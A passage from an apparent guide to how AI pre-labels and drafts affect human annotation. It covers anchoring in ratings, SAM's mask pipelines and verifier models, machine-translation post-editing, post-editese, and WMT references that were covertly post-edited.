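Projects should also calculate α from individual labels, before any vote, because the suggestion moves every rater the same way and voting amplifies the effect. Suppose each rater would choose the suggested label 45% of the time when blind and 70% after seeing it, so that α is about 45%. If five raters vote independently, the suggested label wins 41% of blind votes and 84% of assisted ones. These figures are close to what Schroeder and colleagues found, although real suggestions vary in how attractive they are.

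The same model shows how agreement becomes inflated. Take two raters who agree on 50% of items when blind, and who each match the model on 60%. If each independently adopts 60% of its suggestions:

- Both adopt the suggestion on 36% of items, and always agree.
- Only one adopts it on 48% of items, and the other matches it 60% of the time, which adds 28.8 points of agreement.
- Neither adopts it on 16% of items, and they agree on half of those, which adds 8 points.

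The two raters' agreement rises from 50% to about 73%, though neither understands the task any better. A vendor that reports high agreement on assisted labels should therefore also report how often raters agree when they can't see the pre-filled ratings.

For numerical ratings, a rater can move part of the way toward a suggestion. If raters who don't see the model's rating average 3.0 on the items it rates 4, and raters who do see it average 3.6, the suggestion has moved the average 60% of the way to 4. The project should calculate this percentage separately for each suggested score, because upward and downward shifts can cancel out in an overall average.

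### Critiques and evidence instead of verdicts

A model can also help raters without filling in the rating. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which writes critiques of code to help raters find mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critique also isn't neutral, because a rater who reads that line 12 contains a bug already has most of a verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

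Jain and colleagues, who also worked mainly at Google DeepMind, tested which kinds of help cause this. Their raters decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. In ten experiments with separate groups of raters, the researchers varied how much of the assistant's work the raters saw.

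Raters relied too much on the assistant when they saw its explanations, verdicts and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better on sentences the assistant had judged correctly and no worse on those it had got wrong. Raters can't copy a quotation into the form as an answer, so they have to read it and decide what it shows.

The researchers tested this help on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the assistant had low confidence, and used the assistant's verdicts for the rest. On those 280, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy was 87.7% for the assistant alone, 89.3% with unaided raters judging the 280, and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence. If the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% came entirely from those 280 sentences, seeing the evidence raised raters' accuracy on them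 to about 85%.

As raters gained practice, evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A project that adopts one of these tools should therefore repeat its pilot after raters have used the tool for a while.

A search could support or refute the answers for these sentences, but not a judgment that a reply is patronizing. For that judgment, the nearest equivalent to evidence might be a highlighted passage with no comment. This would probably influence the rater less than a pre-filled rating, but it could still have an effect, because a model might highlight only the rude sentences in a reply.

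### Warnings, several suggestions and late reveals

The easiest remedy is to warn raters. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*. Six analysts matched paragraphs from school improvement plans to a list of 13 topics. They worked on some plans without a model's suggestions, some with suggestions, and others with suggestions and an explicit instruction to be skeptical because of anchoring.

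| | Blind | Suggestions | Suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Analysts adopted about 41% of the suggestions without a warning and 37% with one, according to the adoption formula. With six people, a difference that small could easily be chance. Akter and colleagues suggest that the faster work under a warning may reflect reliance on the model. But analysts did the warned plans last, so practice could explain the faster work just as well.

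Telling people that suggestions came from an AI also made little difference in the New York experiment. More than 80% of GPT-4's suggestions won a majority whether or not the list of tags carried that note. After a warning, raters still have to correct for an influence they may not notice, without knowing which suggestions to doubt.

Discussion with people who have worked blind looks more promising. In an earlier stage of their study, Akter and colleagues had pairs of analysts draw up lists of topics. The blind pair found 15, while the pair who had seen the model's list of eight found only eight. All six analysts then met and agreed on 13 topics, including five that weren't on the model's list. These groups are tiny, but the analysts had a list to discuss that the model hadn't shaped only because one pair had worked blind.

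Another option is to show several suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues think that showing alternatives or the model's confidence might reduce the pull, but they didn't test either. It's doubtful that showing confidence would help, since it was part of the assistance that raters relied on too much in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Several suggestions would at least show raters that more than one answer is defensible. But raters might then consider only the three suggested labels in a list of 20, so a pilot should count how often they choose a label that wasn't suggested. Even if the suggestions come from different models, they may be less varied than they appear, because the models may have similar tendencies.

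The safest design is to show raters the model's label only after they have recorded their own. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that making people decide before they see advice can reduce over-reliance on it. The project can also test models against these first labels and decide separately whether to train on the revised ones.

To save time, a project can review only the items where the model and the rater disagree, but this brings back some of the bias. Suppose a rater matches the model on 600 of 1,000 items, and a senior reviewer looks at the other 400 and changes 100 of them to the model's answer. The match rate rises from 60% to 70%. Because nobody reviews the 600 matches, the review can't move any label away from the model's answer, even where the rater and the model made the same mistake.

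*WhoSaidIt*, whose raters also judged first, describes two safeguards. A senior expert reviewed selected disagreements and also audited random items, which can catch mistakes that the rater and model share. When a case remained ambiguous, the rater's original label stood unless there was clear evidence against it. The study didn't compare this procedure with others, so it's unknown how much the model's labels still influenced raters. The tie-breaking rule is still sensible for subjective ratings, because another defensible answer from the model isn't enough to replace the rater's label.

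## Pre-labeling images and video, from bounding boxes to Segment Anything

Mistakes in an image label are often easy to see. If a model outlines a cyclist but leaves out the front wheel, a rater can spot the gap in a second or two. Partly for that reason, much of the work in image annotation has shifted from drawing labels to checking them. Meta published unusually detailed information about the labeling in its Segment Anything project, where most labels now enter the training data without anyone looking at them.

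### Boxes, polygons, masks and overlap

The cheapest way to mark an object is a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. A box takes four numbers to describe, but a box around an umbrella held at an angle is mostly background. A polygon follows the outline more closely, with straight lines between points the rater places. Segmentation produces a mask, which records whether each pixel belongs to the object, so it can represent holes such as the gap inside the handle of a mug.

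The usual measure of how well two boxes or masks match is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area inside both / area inside at least one

Suppose two raters each draw a square 100 pixels wide, but one square sits 10 pixels to the right of the other. The squares share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so the IoU is 0.82.

An error of the same number of pixels lowers IoU much more for small objects than for large ones. If a mask 100 pixels square is off by one pixel both horizontally and vertically, its IoU with the correct mask is still 0.96. For a mask 10 pixels square, the same error lowers the IoU to 0.68.

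Researchers were looking for alternatives to drawing by hand well before Segment Anything. In 2016, Dim Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed having a model draw boxes while raters only judged whether each box was good enough, and the model used those judgments to improve. A year later, the same group introduced extreme clicking, in which the rater clicks on an object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points instead of dragging a rectangle. Interactive polygon prediction dates from about the same time. A model proposes the points of a polygon, and when the rater moves a wrong one, the model redraws the points that follow. Meta's pipelines later used judgments, clicks and corrections too.

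### A billion masks without a rater

Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, describe how Meta built a model, SAM, and its training data together in three stages.

In the first stage, professional raters clicked on an object and SAM drew a mask almost immediately. The raters then clicked on areas to add or remove, or fixed details with a brush and eraser. Meta retrained SAM six times on the new masks, and the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. Making a mask was then 6.5 times faster than it had been for COCO, an older dataset of everyday images, but still took twice as long as drawing a box by extreme clicking.

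Raters used most of the time they saved to label more objects. The number of masks per image rose from 20 to 44, so the time per image fell only from about 11 minutes to 10. The instructions probably also lowered the average time per mask, because they encouraged raters to go on to the next image once a mask took more than 30 seconds.

Raters had started with the most prominent objects in each image, so the second stage focused on the rest. A detector found objects that were easy to recognize, the software filled in their masks, and raters added whatever was missing. The average time for each mask they added went back up to 34 seconds because the model had taken over the easy objects and raters were left with the hard ones. If raters had been paid a fixed price per mask, their hourly earnings would have dropped by almost 60%.

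The third stage needed no raters. Software placed a grid of 1,024 points on each of 11 million images, and SAM predicted masks at every point. The software kept masks that SAM scored as accurate and that barely changed when the cutoff for including a pixel moved up or down. Removing duplicates left 1.1 billion masks. At 14 seconds per mask, raters would have needed about 4.3 million hours to make them.

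The released dataset contains only these automatic masks, which nobody approved one by one. Raters influenced them indirectly, through the roughly 10 million masks from the first two stages that were used to train SAM.

To check mask quality, professional raters corrected all of the roughly 50,000 masks in 500 random images. For 94% of the masks, the original and corrected versions had an IoU above 0.9. "Segment Anything" compares this with earlier estimates of 0.85 to 0.91 for the agreement between human annotators.

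That comparison favors SAM, because the raters started from SAM's masks and used SAM to help correct them. Two people who outline the same dog independently will differ slightly along its whole edge, even if both do a good job. The comparison also couldn't count objects that SAM had missed, because it included only pairs of masks.

There is better evidence that the masks are useful for training. On 23 other datasets, a model trained only on automatic masks scored just 0.5 points lower in average IoU than one trained on the masks from all three stages.

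### Correcting a video instead of redrawing it

Video takes far more drawing, because an object needs a mask in every frame. *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset whose clips average 14 seconds. Raters labeled six frames per second, so a clip of average length needs 84 masks for each object.

Meta again went through three phases. In the first, raters used the original SAM on each frame separately, which took 37.8 seconds per frame, or 53 minutes per object in an average clip. In the second, they made a mask in the first frame and a tracking model carried it forward. If the model lost the object, they had to make a mask from scratch in that frame and restart the tracking. This phase took 7.4 seconds per frame. In the third, the full SAM 2 stored information about the object from other frames, so raters could repair its mask with a click or two. The time fell to 4.5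 seconds per frame, or about 6 minutes per object.

Separate groups of raters used each method to label the same 452 objects in 169 videos, as a test of whether the faster methods were less accurate. The last three rows of the table give the share of masks that had an IoU above 0.75 with the frame-by-frame version.

| | Frame by frame | Tracking, with masks redrawn | Tracking, with clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
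| Seconds per frame | 37.8 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Frames edited | 100% | 23% | 19% |
| Match, all objects | – | 86.4% | 89.1% |
| Match, small objects | – | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| Match, large objects | – | 97.9% | 100% |

Moving from the second method to the third saved time and slightly improved the match, but more than a quarter of the masks for small objects still didn't match. Some of these mismatches may come from ordinary variation between people, because a one-pixel slip can put a tiny mask below the 0.75 threshold. The experiment didn't include a second group of raters working frame by frame, which would have shown how many.

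With the fastest method, raters checked the model's masks and left them unchanged in 81% of frames. A separate team then judged whether each masklet, meaning an object's masks across the whole video, followed the object correctly, and sent bad ones back for more work.

The same team also checked masklets that SAM 2 had generated without clicks from raters. About 70% of the 642,600 masklets in the released dataset were generated this way, and a person approved them without drawing or correcting them.

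The number of frames raters edited also gave Meta a measure of how hard each object was, with no extra labeling. SAM 2 scored 66.2 on Meta's validation videos after training on the 50,000 masklets with the most edited frames, compared with 63.7 for 50,000 random ones. The benefit was smaller on most other tests, and training on all 190,000 manual masklets raised the score to 69.9. Even so, a project that can train on only part of its data should keep a record of which pre-labels raters changed.

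### Verifier models that check the masks

In the first two projects, raters outlined objects without naming them. SAM 3 has the harder task of finding everything in an image that fits a short phrase such as "striped cat." Even if every outline is perfect, the result can be wrong because it includes the wrong kind of cat or misses a striped one.

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a pipeline that checks for these errors separately:

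1. One model proposes a phrase, and another draws masks on the objects that seem to match it.
2. A mask check accepts or rejects each mask, based on its quality and whether it fits the phrase.
3. A completeness check decides whether the accepted masks cover every matching object. If the image contains no such object, having no masks is correct.
4. Raters fix the images that fail the completeness check, using the original SAM to add missing masks.

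People did both checks at first. After they had worked through 4.3 million image-phrase pairs, Meta used their decisions to fine-tune Llama 3.2, a model that handles text and images, into two verifiers, one for each check. Raters' corrections also became training data, because every mask they added was an example of a good mask and every image they finished was an example of complete labeling.

Meta tested the verifiers on items that several raters had judged. It set aside one rater's answer and treated the majority answer among the others as correct.

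| | Verifier model | Single rater |
|---|---|---|
| Mask check | 77.7% | 75.0% |
| Completeness check | 81.1% | 81.8% |

The verifiers were about as accurate as a single rater, but a single rater disagreed with the majority on roughly a fifth to a quarter of items. A verifier's mistakes may also do more harm than the same number of mistakes spread over many raters. A verifier might accept every chair mask that is missing a leg, whereas a group of people would probably catch some.

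### Where the doubled speed comes from

Verifiers roughly doubled the speed of Meta's pipeline. Carion and colleagues measured this by having the same images labeled in four ways, using phrases for specific foods and drinks. The table gives the average rater time in seconds per image-phrase pair.

| Method | Object absent | Object present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters start from the phrase alone | 71 | 236 | 90 |
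| Raters start from the model's masks | 70 | 205 | 86 |
| Raters do the two checks, then correct | 30 | 207 | 50 |
| Verifiers do the two checks, then raters correct | 6 | 152 | 23 |

Giving raters the model's masks saved only 4 seconds out of 90. Splitting the job into separate checks saved another 36 seconds, nearly all of it on images that didn't contain the object. Raters may be faster when they have only one question to answer.

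The verifiers then cut the average from 50 seconds to 23, but about 21 of the 27 seconds saved also came from images without the object. The averages assume that the object is absent in 88.5% of cases, as in Meta's main training set. Meta had added phrases for which SAM 3 wrongly drew masks, such as the name of a similar breed of cat, so that the model would learn to draw no mask when the object is absent.

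A vendor with a different mix of images shouldn't expect the same gain. If half the phrases had a matching object, verifiers would make the pipeline only 1.5 times as fast, because someone often still has to draw the object when it is present.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about quality than about speed. Carion and colleagues conclude that the four methods produce labels of similar quality because the verifiers are about as accurate as people. However, the verifiers in the timing test hadn't been trained on food and drink, and they found that the completeness verifier usually does worse than people in a new domain until it has a few thousand examples from it. If it wrongly passes an image as complete, no rater sees the missing object. Some of the speedup may therefore have come from missing objects that people would have caught.

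A separate experiment suggests that this drawback is modest, at least for training. Meta trained models on food images with the model's raw masks, masks that the verifiers had filtered, or masks that people had checked and corrected. When Meta mixed in general high-quality data, the verifier-filtered masks did slightly worse than the human-checked ones at first but eventually caught up, while the raw masks remained far behind. Without the general data, the gap between filtered and human-checked masks was wider, mainly because of missing objects.

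Meta calls its main SAM 3 image dataset "high quality", but that name doesn't distinguish masks that people approved from masks that AI verifiers approved. A buyer who wants human-approved labels would need to know who approved each of the dataset's 52 million masks. A second dataset has 1.4 billion masks that only models produced and checked.

### Why masks are easier to check than opinions

Anyone can see that a mask that spills onto the pavement is wrong, without a long guideline. Beck and colleagues' reviewers usually caught swapped digits, which are a similar kind of error, but usually missed rule errors. Someone who sees the wrong outline also knows how to fix it, often with one click.

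Checking seems to be easier than drawing for models too. When Carion and colleagues used the two verifiers to filter SAM 3's answers on a test set, its score rose from 54.0 to 62.3 out of 100, closing nearly half the gap to the human score of 72.8. The score combines how well the model recognizes whether an object is present with how well it outlines the object, and most of the improvement came from the first of these.

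Several experts can also label the same test image, which gives a reasonable estimate of how much competent people differ. Meta did this for its most carefully labeled test set, SA-Co/Gold. For phrases with a matching object, three raters each made masks from scratch without seeing SAM 3's output. Most phrases chosen to match nothing in the image had only one label, because there were too many to label three times.

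The three raters disagreed surprisingly often. On the items that all three had labeled, two raters picked at random scored 55.5 against each other. Choosing the two who agreed best on each item raised the score to 76.2. Some of the disagreement comes from the phrases, because labels that depend on words share some of the difficulty of subjective ratings. It isn't obvious whether "mirror" includes the frame, and people have different ideas of what counts as "large."

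Meta calculated SAM 3's published score of 54.1 by comparing the model's answers with whichever of the three raters' answers they matched best. The comparable human score is 72.8, which Meta gets by choosing the best-matching pair. The score for two random raters is only slightly higher than SAM 3's, but Meta doesn't select the best match for that score.

Raters could also reject a phrase if it was vague, or if they looked it up and still couldn't tell whether the object was present. This is sensible for training data, where forced guesses aren't useful. But it also removes some of the hardest items, such as rare species, which raises agreement and makes the task look easier than it is.

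### Missed objects and specialist images

A missing mask is harder to notice than a bad one because nothing on the screen draws the rater's attention to it. "Segment Anything" tested a slightly modified version of SAM's automatic process on LVIS, a dataset with more than a thousand kinds of object. The process scored 86.9% for large objects but only 45.5% for small ones on a measure of how many objects it found and outlined accurately. A detector trained on LVIS did only somewhat better on small objects, at 51.7%. A project that needs to find distant pedestrians would be unwise to accept automatic masks without having a person look for missed objects.

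Pre-labels can also help raters find objects. When Carion and colleagues gave raters the model's masklets for videos, the raters took 40% longer than those who started from scratch, but labeled 9% more objects. Each extra object took about an hour of rater time. That is too long for ordinary training data, but might be worthwhile for a test set, where a model is penalized for finding an object that the raters missed.

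The result matters for pilots with a blind control arm. If raters working without pre-labels miss objects, treating their labels as ground truth means counting some of the model's correct masks as errors. It's better to have an expert review every object that appears in only one set of labels, without telling them which set it came from.

The argument that errors are visible is weaker for specialist images. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 performs poorly on medical terms, types of aircraft and unusual image types such as thermal photographs. An ordinary rater may also miss the errors in these images, since she can see that a mask has a ragged edge but can't tell whether the gray patch inside it is a tumor.

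A small number of expert labels can help a lot in these cases. On RF100-VL, a collection of object-detection datasets from many specialist fields, SAM 3's average precision rose from 15.2 to 36.5 after training on a handful of labeled examples (the "10-shot" setting). That score is still too low to justify accepting its boxes without review. A vendor entering a new field should also retest its verifiers there, since good results on web photographs are weak evidence of how they will perform on X-rays.

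Even on familiar images, each version of SAM has weaknesses that raters should look for. The original can miss fine details and add small, disconnected patches. SAM 2 can lose an object in a crowd or after it has been hidden for a long time, and it may confuse similar objects, such as identical juggling balls. A rater who checks only the first and last frames could easily miss a swap in between.

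### Test masks drawn with a related tool

A model's score depends on who or what drew the test masks. Ravi and colleagues made theirs frame by frame with the original SAM to avoid favoring SAM 2. The raters who labeled SA-Co/Gold also used the original SAM rather than SAM 3.

This keeps the tested model's own output out of the answer key, but the tools are closely related. SAM 2 and SAM 3 build on the original SAM's design, and raters used the original SAM to make part of the newer models' training data. If SAM tends to smooth over thin details and raters don't correct its masks, a newer version with the same tendency will score well, while a more precise competitor will lose points. Berzak and colleagues' two parsers gained from shared tendencies in the same way.

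Some of SAM 3's other test sets carry a greater risk. Where an existing dataset had boxes but no masks, Meta used SAM 2 to draw the masks from the boxes. A person chose each object, but a direct predecessor of SAM 3 drew its edges, so high scores on those images may partly reflect SAM 3's similarity to SAM 2.

Masks made without a model also have quirks, such as those in LVIS, which are simple polygons without holes. Mintun and colleagues found that a detector trained on LVIS scored higher than SAM on the LVIS test masks (46.6 against 44.7 in average precision), but people who rated both models' masks from 1 to 10 gave SAM's higher scores. They suspect that the detector had learned the quirks of LVIS, which SAM had not been trained on.

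A buyer comparing two models can check whether SAM-drawn test masks favor one of them by having raters outline a random sample of the test objects by hand. If one model leads by three points on the SAM-drawn masks but the two are level on the hand-drawn masks of the same objects, SAM may account for the lead. Raters can then view the two models' masks side by side, without knowing which model produced each, and choose the one that fits the object better.

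## Translators who edit machine output

A rater can stop correcting a mask when it fits the object, but text has no such stopping point, because most sentences can be worded in several acceptable ways and the draft already uses one of them. Translators have the longest experience of this problem. They call correcting machine output post-editing, and their field was holding conferences on it by 1981, according to *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013).

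### Light and full post-editing

In light post-editing, the translator makes only the changes the text needs to be acceptable. She corrects a wrong dosage but leaves a clumsy sentence alone if its meaning is clear. In full post-editing, she aims for the quality of a translation made from scratch, so she rewrites the clumsy sentence too.

The international standard, ISO 18587, sets requirements for full post-editing by people and for the skills they need. It covers light post-editing only in an annex that sets no requirements. The first edition, from April 2017, is still current, but ISO has marked it for revision. According to ATC, a British translation trade association, the new version will put more emphasis on what the customer asks for.

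A translator can follow the standard, checking every sentence against the source, and still change very little of a good draft.

### Measuring the edits

The usual measure of how much she changed is HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of post-editing in several languages, counts four kinds of edit and adjusts for length:

HTER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions + shifts) / words in the accepted text

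A shift moves a word or phrase to another place, and counts as one edit however long the phrase is.

Green and colleagues give an example from an article on schizophrenia, in which disorganized thinking "may range from loss of train of thought" to incoherence. Google Translate's French draft began *Celui-ci peut aller de la perte d'un train de la pensée*, but *train* in French means a railway train. The translator changed this to *Ceux-ci peuvent aller de la perte du fil de la pensée*, substituting four words (*Ceux-ci*, *peuvent*, *du* and *fil*) in a passage of 11, so HTER is 4/11, or 36%. Software that splits *d'un* into two words would count five edits and report 45%.

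HTER compares only the draft and the final text, so it misses work that doesn't change the text. If a translator spends ten minutes confirming that the draft has the right drug name, that time adds nothing to the score. Even so, *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) found that measures of this kind tracked effort better than people's ratings of the draft or comparisons with a separate translation.

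The score also depends on the language and the editor. In *DivEMT*, drafts needed more edits on average in languages that are less related to English or have more word forms. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) found that two groups of post-editors had different edit rates on specialized texts, perhaps because people from the translation community follow the profession's guidelines. A low HTER can therefore mean that the draft was good or that the editor had learned to make few changes.

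### What drafts do to speed and quality

Green and colleagues hired 48 freelance translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German, to translate 27 sentences from English Wikipedia. The researchers randomized which sentences came with a Google Translate draft that the translators could edit, keep or delete. For the other sentences, the translators started with an empty text box. Crowdworkers then ranked the finished translations.

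Post-editing was faster and produced better translations in all three languages, although the evidence of better quality was weaker for German. The time saved varies by job. In trials at Adobe that Green and colleagues cite, post-editing cut translation time by 22% to 51% on a small job and by 40% to 45% on a large one. Translators at another company, Tilde, also got faster, but all of them made more errors.

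The experiment may have slightly favored post-editing. The software submitted whatever was in the box after three minutes without a keystroke, which put translators who started with an empty box at a disadvantage. Translators also couldn't see the whole document or return to a sentence, so the experiment didn't test whether post-edited sentences fit together as well as ones translated from scratch.

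The final translations were closer to Google's drafts when translators had seen the drafts than when they hadn't, so drafts influence a translator's wording much as pre-filled ratings influence a rater's judgment.

Machine translation has improved greatly since 2012, and more recent work tests whether software can direct post-editors to the errors that remain. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) had 24 professionals edit neural translations of medical abstracts and social media posts into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights. Others saw highlights on words that earlier translators had changed, that the translation model was uncertain about, or that a trained error detector had flagged. The table gives the share of the text they edited.

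| | No highlights | Earlier translators' changes | Model's uncertainty | Error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 5% | 12% | 13% | 16% |
| English to Dutch | 14% | 10% | 11% | 9% |

Highlights more than doubled editing in Italian and reduced it by about a third in Dutch. Each cell had three translators, so individual habits could explain part of this, though the pattern held for everyone in each language. Translators with highlights tended to be slower on medical texts and faster on social media, perhaps because they had to look up suspicious medical terms but could fix stylistic slips quickly.

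Sarti and colleagues had also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without them. Yet most said that the highlights neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors they would have missed. Project managers who want to know whether a tool affects their raters should therefore measure the effect instead of asking the raters.

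Language models can also post-edit, but they can change far too much. *In the Blind* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a post-editor of translations that were mostly right already. With the first two prompts, the model rewrote more than 99% of the documents and lost some details it should have kept, such as numbers. Pointing out suspected errors made this slightly worse. With a third prompt, which required minimal edits and described the quality scores as unreliable hints, the model's output preserved more of these details than the unedited translations did. When a vendor describes a text as "post-edited", a buyer should therefore ask whether a person edited it.

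### Paying by the edit

Green and colleagues advertised a flat price of 8.5 cents per English word, with or without a draft. A client can instead pay by edit rate. Software calculates HTER after the job, and the fee rises with the score. This method pays only for changes, although much of the work is checking. It still seems fair in that a bad draft takes more work than a good one, and nobody has to agree in advance how bad the draft is.

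In this example, a 1,000-word draft needs 100 edits. Careful checking takes an hour, and each edit adds 12 seconds. One client pays a flat $40, and another pays $30 plus $1 per percentage point of HTER. The table compares a careful translator with one who also makes 100 needless word swaps at 6 seconds each, and with one who halves the checking time and so makes only 70 of the needed edits.

| | Time | Flat fee, per hour | Edit-based fee, per hour |
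|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 min | $30 | $30 |
| Careful, with needless swaps | 90 min | $27 | $33 |
| Hasty | 44 min | $55 | $50 |

In this example, the edit-based fee makes needless edits profitable and only slightly reduces the reward for rushing. Rushing is also easier to catch than needless editing, because a client can plant errors, as Sarti and colleagues did. Needless swaps aren't mistakes, so they will pass most quality checks, and they make the text look more human than it is. Hourly pay removes both incentives, but the client then pays for slow work.

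### Post-editese

Translators have long known that translations differ from texts written directly in a language. They tend to be simpler, more conventional and closer to the source language's way of putting things, which scholars call translationese. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, tested whether post-edited translations differ in turn from those made from scratch. He used three collections of news and subtitles, with six comparisons between them, and four measures:

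- **Word variety** is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, or 0.8.
- **Content words** are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as a share of all words.
- **Length difference** is how far the translation's length departs from the source's, as a share of the source's length.
- **Grammatical distance** uses two statistical models of word-class sequences such as "adjective, noun, verb", one for each language. It is the translation's perplexity (how badly a model predicts it) under the source-language model minus its perplexity under the target-language model. A low result means that the sentence patterns resemble the source language's.

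The table shows how post-edited text and raw machine output compared with translations from scratch, as a range over the six comparisons.

| | Post-edited | Raw machine output |
|---|---|---|
| Word variety | 1.2% to 4.8% lower | 2.9% to 10.9% lower |
| Content words | 0.5% to 4.3% lower | 0.7% to 5.1% lower |
| Length difference | 38.5% lower to 6.7% higher | 9.1% to 38.5% lower |
| Grammatical distance | 2.0% to 13.8% lower | 3.1% to 33.7% lower |

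In every comparison, post-edited text used a wider variety of words than raw machine output but a narrower one than human translation. Editors restored only some of the variety that the machine had removed.

Two of the three collections are poor tests, as Toral acknowledges. In one, the translations from scratch came from a Czech original, while the machine worked from another language. In another, professionals did the post-editing, but volunteers may have done the translations from scratch. In the third, Chinese news translated into English, professionals did both, and the post-editing was full rather than light. The post-edited versions there had 4.8% less word variety than the translations from scratch, the largest gap, but their share of content words was only 0.5% lower.

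Toral reports that in an earlier study by Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017), neither translation students nor a classifier trained on 55 features of the text could pick out post-edited Dutch news articles. The two studies' results are compatible, because a difference of a few percent can be clear across 1,000 sentences but too small to identify a single post-edited article. Unedited machine output is much easier to recognize. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which software distinguished language models' translations from human ones almost perfectly.

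Better drafts won't necessarily solve the problem. In the subtitles, drafts from neural systems needed less correction than those from older statistical systems, but the post-edited text had less word variety. Toral's data are from 2019 or earlier, so the size of the effect could be quite different with current language models.

Readers may not mind the slightly narrower vocabulary of post-edited translations. Judges in Green and colleagues' study preferred the post-edited versions, and in a study of library leaflets that Toral cites, 49% of readers chose a post-edited version and 42% chose the one translated from scratch. The narrower vocabulary hardly matters in a single leaflet, but a model trained on a million such texts has more opportunity to pick up the pattern, and a buyer who paid for human translations would have no reason to look for it.

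### Post-edited references at WMT

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition between translation systems. Its organizers pay agencies for reference translations, which automatic metrics compare with each system's output. A classic metric, BLEU, scores their overlap in words and short phrases from 0 to 100. In its 2020 instructions, WMT told agencies to translate from scratch and warned that it could detect post-editing.

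One agency post-edited machine output anyway, and the organizers didn't notice. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021, *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*) became suspicious because the output of ONLINE-B, an anonymous commercial system, was closest to the Czech reference, even though people had rated it well below the best system, CUNI-DocTransformer. They commissioned two new references, translated from scratch.

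| | ONLINE-B | CUNI-DocTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, official reference | 41.1 | 35.9 |
| BLEU, first new reference | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| BLEU, second new reference | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Official human rating (0–100) | 70.5 | 82.8 |

ONLINE-B led by five points on the reference made from its own output but lost on the other two. Popel had built the competing system, but the official human ratings also put that system well ahead. The reference did not affect those ratings because the judges compared each translation with the English source.

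The reference also contained ONLINE-B's mistakes. Both changed the company name Endeavor to "Endeavour", and both turned an invitation to a "Taco Tuesday" dinner into an invitation to a restaurant of that name. The agency eventually admitted what it had done. Judges rated the official reference above every system, so the translation was good, even though it was a poor standard for evaluating the systems.

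WMT found a similar case the next year. Akhbardeh, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Findings of the 2021 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT21)* that a second reference for German and English was post-edited output from a competing online system. The organizers discarded it, and Microsoft paid for a replacement.

Machine-made references can make a metric less reliable even when they come from a system outside the comparison. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (Vamvas, Domhan et al., 2023) used machine translations without marked errors as a stand-in for post-edited references, always from a system other than the ones being compared. BLEU put pairs of systems in the same order as human judges 74% of the time with ordinary references, but 65% of the time with the machine-made ones. COMET, a metric trained on human judgments, barely changed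 (69.3% and 68.5%), so a trained metric may tolerate some post-editing in its references. The test did not cover the Czech case, in which a system is scored against an edited copy of its own output.

### From translations to other written labels

Several of these lessons apply to any draft that a rater edits. Post-editing can save time and improve quality but still leave traces of the model throughout a dataset. Pay also affects which edits people make.

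The reassuring results on quality are harder to apply outside translation. A translator has a source text that fixes the facts, the argument and usually the order, so she can check the draft against it line by line and notice omissions. The wording can still vary widely. The two new Czech references scored only 26 BLEU against each other, less than either scored against CUNI-DocTransformer's output.

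A prompt such as "Give advice to someone who has just lost their job" constrains an answer far less than a source text constrains a translation. One person might write about money and another about grief, but someone editing a draft about money has no source text that would lead them to consider grief. The draft can therefore determine an answer's content as well as its wording, and editing may narrow the range of answers more than it narrows a translator's vocabulary.

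An edit rate is also less informative for advice than for translation. In translation, an HTER of 10% suggests that the draft was mostly right. For advice, it may only mean that the draft was good enough to keep, and that the same rater would have written something entirely different without it. A blind control arm, in which raters write answers without seeing the draft, can help distinguish these cases. If the control answers differ from the model's drafts by 90% and the edited answers differ by 10%, the drafts supplied most of the wording in the edited answers.

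## Model drafts that people edit for language-model training

Even if an editor changes only one word of a model's answer, that word may be most of what the next model learns from the edited answer. This depends largely on whether the developer trains on the edited answer alone or on the difference between the two versions.

### Editing a draft into a demonstration

In the simplest procedure, a rater corrects a model's answer, and the corrected text becomes a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. By submitting the text, the rater also endorses the parts she left unchanged.

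Training gives the words she typed the same weight as the words she left alone. For a prompt x and an answer with words y₁ to yₙ, fine-tuning minimizes:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

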